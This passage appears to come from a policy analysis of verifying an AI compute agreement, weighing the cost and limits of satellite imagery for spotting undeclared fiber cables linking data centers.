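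An agreement would give the verifier a better list of sites than the public has, because parties would have to declare theirs. Intelligence agencies may know of others. Public coverage is best in the United States, where permits and company statements are easy to find. It is more limited abroad, although Epoch AI has analyzed some important sites, such as Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia.

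### Whether the search is worth running

The best argument for searching around known sites is the low cost. The Federation of American Scientists gives prices for commercial images starting at roughly $15 per square kilometer. At that price, covering the two circles every week would cost about $122,000 a year. The sharpest new images can cost more than ten times as much as the cheapest, but even those would be a trivial expense for a government enforcing an agreement. By comparison, Epoch AI puts the capital cost of an AI data center at $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment.

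The images also wouldn't have to be conclusive, because inspectors who saw an undeclared trench in them could ask where it went and open the nearest vault. An alarm every six weeks would be easy to follow up, and even one a week would be manageable. But covering the ellipse once with sharp images would cost at least $9 million, so a verifier would have to start with free or coarser images and buy sharp ones only where something looked suspicious.

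The argument against relying on the search is that it would miss the most likely links. The most serious problem may be declared cables. RVA assumes connections with 864 strands each for new data centers, while Epoch AI's 10 GW design needs 240 strands between neighboring sites. A single ordinary connection could therefore carry both forbidden and permitted traffic, if enough strands were free along the rest of the route. The verifier would see the trench and correctly match it to a declared cable, so the search would not flag the link.

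For sites close to a dense fiber network, the pessimistic view is more convincing. Images showing no construction there would be almost no evidence about whether the sites were linked. Imagery should be more useful at remote sites. RVA calculates that a randomly chosen place in the United States is about 20 miles from the nearest point where a data center could connect to the main network, and some network companies expect about 50 miles for new rural sites. Without existing conduit, crews would have to dig most of that distance, so the verifier would have a good chance of seeing when each cable went in and how many there were.
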